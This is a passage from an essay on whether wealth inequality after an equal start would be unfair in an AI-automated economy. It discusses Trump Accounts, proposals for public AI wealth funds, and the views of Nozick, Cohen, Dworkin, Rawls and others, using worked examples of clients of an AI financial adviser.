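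The nearest American equivalent to a grant at birth is the Trump Account, an investment account for people under 18. According to the US government's *The American Dream Starts Now*, children born from 2025 to 2028 can receive $1,000, and other people can add up to $5,000 a year. *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts* (2026) reports that on 1 October more than 60 million additional children had accounts waiting for them.

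An eligible child gets the $1,000 only after a parent or guardian downloads an app, verifies their identity and claims the account. PBS News' *Your child may be automatically enrolled in a Trump Account* (2026) notes that a child may have an account without the parents realising it. An AI adviser could easily prompt them to claim it.

Contributions are the bigger source of inequality. At a 5% return, a $1,000 grant grows to about $2,400 in 18 years. If a family also adds $5,000 at the end of each year, the account reaches about $143,000, nearly 60 times as much. The grants are also tiny compared with the taxes calculated above. With about 3.6 million births a year, they cost about $3.6 billion annually, well under 0.01% of American household wealth.

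Proposals for public funds are much larger. In June, *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (Hale, 2026) reported Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to own 50% of major AI companies. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) puts the proposed fund's value at $7 trillion and argues that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually finance such funds.

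Seven trillion dollars is about $20,000 for each American, or around 4% of household wealth. If people could not sell their claims on the fund, and private wealth stayed as unequal as before, the formula above implies that the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.75 to about 0.72. The actual fall would be somewhat larger, because the state would be taking shares that mostly belong to rich people. The fund would also have the problem Imas described, since all its money would be in one industry.

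Stanciuc (2026) reports in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* that 69% of people surveyed supported making AI companies give half of their stock to a public wealth fund. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). But Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want the government as a shareholder to protect them from regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit.

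AI companies have not settled on one policy. Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that OpenAI's Sam Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough and favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give citizens a stake in what AI produces. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic lists basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity as possible responses to extreme unemployment, but says it is less certain what would be right in that case. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 policies and recommends starting with a negative income tax.

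A negative income tax would protect people from poverty if AI took their jobs, but it would do little to keep their wealth equal unless they saved part of the payments. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) analyse several scenarios for AI and the American economy, and see particular value in policies that would work in more than one of them. A progressive wealth tax has an advantage by that test after an equal start, because hardly anyone would have to pay it if good advice and wages kept fortunes close together.

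## Whether inequality after an equal start is unfair

A yearly wealth tax could keep fortunes close together after an equal start, but that is a reason to adopt one only if the inequality it prevents would be unfair or harmful. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be, partly because they disagree about what we need to know to judge a distribution of wealth.

The Gini coefficient depends only on how much each person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives an example where that is too little information to judge fairness. Three people could have incomes of 12, 10 and 9, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.10, or 20, 8 and 8, which gives 0.33. In the first case, the person with 12 has to work like a slave for the other two for one week a month, and would earn 20 if completely free. Hardly anyone would call the more equal distribution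 fairer.

### Nozick's basketball player

In *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argues that a distribution is just if everyone acquired their property justly. He asks readers to imagine that their favourite distribution already exists, perhaps equal shares for everyone. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. Over the season, a million people come to watch, and each drops a quarter into a box with Chamberlain's name on it. He ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has.

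Nozick's argument that this is just has four premises:

1. The starting distribution was just.
2. People may do what they like with their just shares, as long as they don't violate anyone's rights.
3. The fans paid Chamberlain voluntarily.
4. Whatever comes out of a just situation by just steps is itself just.

If Nozick's argument works, it also justifies most of the inequality that would follow an equal division of wealth, including the surgeon's higher pay and the thrifty person's larger savings. It doesn't justify the gains of the Russian fund directors who disappeared with other people's vouchers, because Nozick excludes theft and fraud. He would probably have opposed the equal division, since it takes property from people who may have acquired it justly, but he aimed the argument at people who would approve of the division.

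Nozick adds that a government can maintain equality only by interfering continually in people's lives, which Hume had also feared. It has to stop people from making payments like the fans' or take the money back afterwards. Nozick thinks it unrealistic to expect people to preserve equality voluntarily, because they would all have to want it, know which of their actions would upset it, and coordinate with strangers. An AI adviser that everyone used could supply the information and much of the coordination, but it couldn't make people want equality.

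He also compares taxes on wages to forced labour, arguing that taking the pay from five hours' work is like making someone work five hours for another person's purposes. This comparison is a weaker objection to taxes on capital. Someone whose index fund earns $5,000 in a year didn't work for that money, and under full automation nobody would work for their income. The objection is harder to dismiss when people saved the money from their wages.

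### What the fans agreed to

Nozick asks how anyone outside the deal could complain, since they still have everything they had before. The philosopher G. A. Cohen replies that what people can do with their money depends partly on how much others have. For example, if one family can outbid everyone else for land in a town, the other residents' savings are worth less there. *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005) quotes Cohen extending this to people "as yet unborn", who may also have an interest in stopping the deal.

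Compound returns make the effect on later generations much larger. If Chamberlain's family reinvested his $250,000 at 5%, it would grow to about $33 million in a century. A fan who stayed at home and invested the quarter at the same rate would leave their descendants $33. Weltman (2024), in *Robert Nozick's "Wilt Chamberlain" Argument for Libertarianism*, describes how such a family could buy apartments, live on the rent and pass the property down, until society had class divisions that lasted for centuries.

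Cohen also doubts that the fans agreed to as much as Nozick assumes. Someone who happily pays 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play hasn't necessarily agreed that he should become far richer and more powerful than everyone else. Many fans might prefer to live in an equal society, but one fan who stayed away would reduce Chamberlain's income by only 25 cents. If they voted for a tax on large fortunes, they could watch the game and keep their society fairly equal. This is a good reply on behalf of fans who value equality, but an objection to payments by fans who care more about basketball has to rest on the effects on other people.

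Bruenig writes in *The late Nozick warmed up to coercive violence* that Nozick later came to think inequalities "seem unfair" when heirs pass their inheritance on to another generation, partly because the original owner may never have known the people who receive it. Nozick proposed subtracting what people had inherited from what they could leave to others. Someone who inherited $1 million and died with $1.5 million could leave only $500,000. Salsman reports that Nozick also amended his view that taxation amounts to forced labour.

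The proposal would limit old fortunes less than it seems to if it subtracted only the sum an heir originally inherited. An heir who inherited $1 million and left it invested at 5% a year for 30 years would have $4.3 million, and could still pass on $3.3 million.

### Choices and bad luck

In his two-part article "What Is Equality?" (1981), Ronald Dworkin started from an equal division of resources and asked what should happen next. He counts a division as equal if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle of resources to their own. As Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* explains, a market economy soon fails this test because some people end up with less through bad luck rather than choice.

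Dworkin therefore rejects the view that an equal start makes every later result fair. If talent and luck don't justify letting the quickest people grab the most on the first day, it is hard to see why they would justify some people having more a year later.

For Dworkin, whether unequal wealth is unfair depends on its cause. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) quotes his view that some people may have more because they "choose to invest rather than consume", or because they do more profitable work, but not because they have more natural ability. A surgeon could therefore keep the extra pay for working long hours but not the extra pay for having a rare talent, although in practice nobody can separate the two on a payslip.

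Dworkin also distinguishes two kinds of luck. Option luck is the result of a gamble that a person could have declined, while brute luck is luck they could not have avoided. In an example from Boston Review, a pedestrian on a crossing has bad brute luck if a truck runs a red light and hits them. A pedestrian who is hit while jaywalking has bad option luck, because they chose to take the risk.

Suppose Maya, Tom and Ruth each start with $100,000 and have the same AI adviser. It recommends an index fund that earns 5% a year. After 30 years, this would give each of them about $432,000, but they all end up with less.

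| What happened | Wealth after 30 years | Cause of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Maya spent two-fifths of her returns every year | $243,000 | Her choice |
| Tom put half his money into one company, which failed immediately | $216,000 | Option luck |
| Ruth fell ill and immediately spent half her money on treatment | $216,000 | Brute luck |

Tom and Ruth end up with the same amount, but Dworkin would compensate only Ruth. Maya has no claim either, because she has already enjoyed what she spent.

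If Ruth turned down affordable health insurance, she took a gamble, and her medical bills are partly a matter of option luck. An adviser that found suitable insurance for every client on the first day would turn a lot of brute luck into option luck, and clients who refused the insurance would have a weaker claim to help. But someone who was already too ill to work when the wealth was divided could not have insured against that illness.

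Dworkin's solution for people who are too ill to work is hypothetical insurance. The state estimates how much cover people would have bought if they had not known who would be ill, collects the average premium through taxes, and pays benefits to those who are ill. If one person in ten faced a loss of $50,000, and people would have insured against the full amount, everyone would pay $5,000. One objection, from Pomona College, is that people who never chose this imaginary policy have not gambled on anything, so the policy can't turn their bad luck into a choice. That seems right, but people who are too ill to work still get the money, which is the main purpose of the scheme.

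### Does good advice make a loss the client's own?

Tom's adviser recommended an index fund, and Tom understood the risk of choosing one company instead, so he doesn't have the reasonable excuse of someone who loses their savings because nobody explained diversification. In cases like this, good advice makes the client more responsible for a loss.

The conclusion is less secure if clients differ in their ability to use the advice. In Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation, people who knew less about finance wrote prompts that led to worse advice, and they didn't choose to be bad at writing prompts. Maya's temperament or upbringing may also make it harder for her than for other people to leave money alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* notes a similar problem with effort, which may be inseparable from talent. If self-control is also partly luck, Dworkin's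 approach would give Maya some claim to compensation after all.

Delegation also makes clients less responsible for their losses. If Tom had let the adviser manage his money and it had invested in the company that failed, the only decision he made would have been to trust a system with an excellent record. His loss would be closer to brute luck, and he might reasonably expect compensation from the firm that ran the adviser.

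Even with perfect information, people would disagree about whether unequal results from gambles are fair. Suppose two clients know the odds exactly, and each bets $50,000 on a coin toss. One wins and the other loses, and the only difference between them is luck. The philosopher Carl Knight, in *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism*, thinks equality requires correcting for this kind of luck too. In his last criticism of Dworkin, Cohen argued that such inequalities are never fully just. Williams (2013), in *How Gifts and Gambles Preserve Justice*, replies that people's choices can sometimes make an inequality fully just.

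Dworkin's own defence was that if winners had to share with losers, nobody could really gamble, and people who wanted a risky life could not have one. This is convincing in Tom's case, since he could have bought the index fund and avoided nearly all individual risk. It is less convincing for founders who have to keep most of their wealth in their own companies. Everyone benefits if somebody starts new companies, so there is a better case for sharing some of these founders' losses and gains.

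### Rules that keep correcting

John Rawls thought it was a mistake to judge each transaction separately, because a long series of fair deals can destroy the conditions that made them fair, such as roughly equal opportunities and bargaining power. No individual buyer or seller can prevent this, so Rawls relies on taxes, inheritance laws and other public rules to keep correcting the results. People can then do as they like within those rules.

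On this view, Chamberlain never had a right to keep the whole $250,000. At a 70% tax rate, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's figure, he was entitled to $75,000 and could have known this when he signed the contract. Rawls stresses that such taxes are "all in principle foreseeable".

Libertarians answer that the economy changes in ways nobody can foresee, so the government would have to keep changing the taxes. Rawls admitted that adjustments would always be necessary. Automation could require a very large adjustment, because a higher return on capital raises the tax needed to restrain determined savers. People who had planned for a lower tax rate would have reason to feel cheated. A government could partly avoid this by announcing a formula in advance, such as a tax rate that rises with the average return.

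Rawls's difference principle allows inequality that makes the worst-off people better off than they would be under any other arrangement. Suppose a capital tax slowed growth and eventually left the economy 40% as large as it would have been without the tax. Someone with half the average wealth in the untaxed economy would then be richer than the average person in the taxed one, but someone with a tenth of the average would be poorer. Without wages to help the poorest catch up, the untaxed economy would probably have many people that poor.

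*The Stakeholder Society* (1999), by Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott, proposes both an equal start and continuing correction of later inequality. Every American would receive $80,000 in early adulthood, funded by a yearly 2% tax on wealth. Recipients who could afford it would repay the money with interest when they died.

People who wasted their grant would not get another, so adults would live with the results of their own choices. Their children would still receive grants and would not start with nothing because of a parent's mistake or illness. A single division of wealth would not protect people born after it in this way. The grants would not make young people's wealth equal, since rich parents could still add gifts.

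### Having enough

Another view is that wealth gaps don't matter if everyone has enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended this view in his 1987 essay "Equality as a Moral Ideal", and Zvi defends a version of it for a rich automated economy. Zvi asks why anyone should care that one person has a million dollars and a nice apartment while another owns the Andromeda galaxy. He would happily accept other people owning galaxies if he had a thousand times as much as he has now and he and his loved ones didn't age or die. He also cites a meta-study in *Nature*, which concluded that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health.

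On this view, the state needs to guarantee a minimum but doesn't have to narrow the gaps above it. In a very rich society this could be cheap. If average wealth were $20 million per person, an annual wealth tax of 0.5% would pay everyone $100,000 a year.

Even Nozick's theory might require a minimum under full automation. He accepts that nobody may buy all the drinkable water in the world, and that the owner of the only remaining well in a desert may not charge whatever they like. More generally, he thinks people deserve compensation if others' ownership of natural resources leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. He thinks today's market economies easily meet this condition because they make nearly everyone richer. But a person with no capital, no land and no way to earn a wage could be worse off than someone who gathered food on unowned land.

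It is harder to say how much is enough when some people are extremely rich, because Cohen's point about bidding applies here too. Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires competing for the world's most beautiful beach, which nobody living on a guaranteed income could afford. That may not be a serious injustice when only a beach is at stake, but it might be if people lost access to the only land near their families.

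### Wealth as political power

Zvi accepts that "sufficient wealth soon becomes power" is a good argument against being satisfied with enough. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who describes a fear that rich people will tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons or buy news media to promote their views. Graham used to be able to say that technology billionaires didn't do such things. He now writes that all three have happened, although he thinks most technology billionaires still just want to work on their products.

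Owning capital in general gives people more power than owning a single industry. Trammell and Patel mention that two private firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, which threatens no one. But they expect that if a few people owned most of the country's capital, political and military power would become concentrated too.

The worry about power applies whether or not people deserve their wealth, because a fortune built through thrift can buy as many newspapers as one that came from luck. Maya would have no grounds to complain that a more patient neighbour was richer than her, but she could object if the neighbour became rich enough to choose her government.

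This reason for redistribution also calls for a target other than the Gini coefficient, which barely changes when one person becomes enormously rich. A state worried about power would tax or break up that fortune and could ignore the gaps between ordinary savers. It could also limit what money can buy, through laws on campaign spending, bribery and media ownership, but very rich people could use their influence to weaken those laws.

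Power also affects whether a guaranteed minimum would last. Governments now depend on ordinary people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Zvi argues that if machines did all of this, people without capital would have no leverage, and any payments they received would in effect be charity, lasting only as long as the people in control chose to give it. Universal basic capital would be safer only if the law continued to protect small owners.
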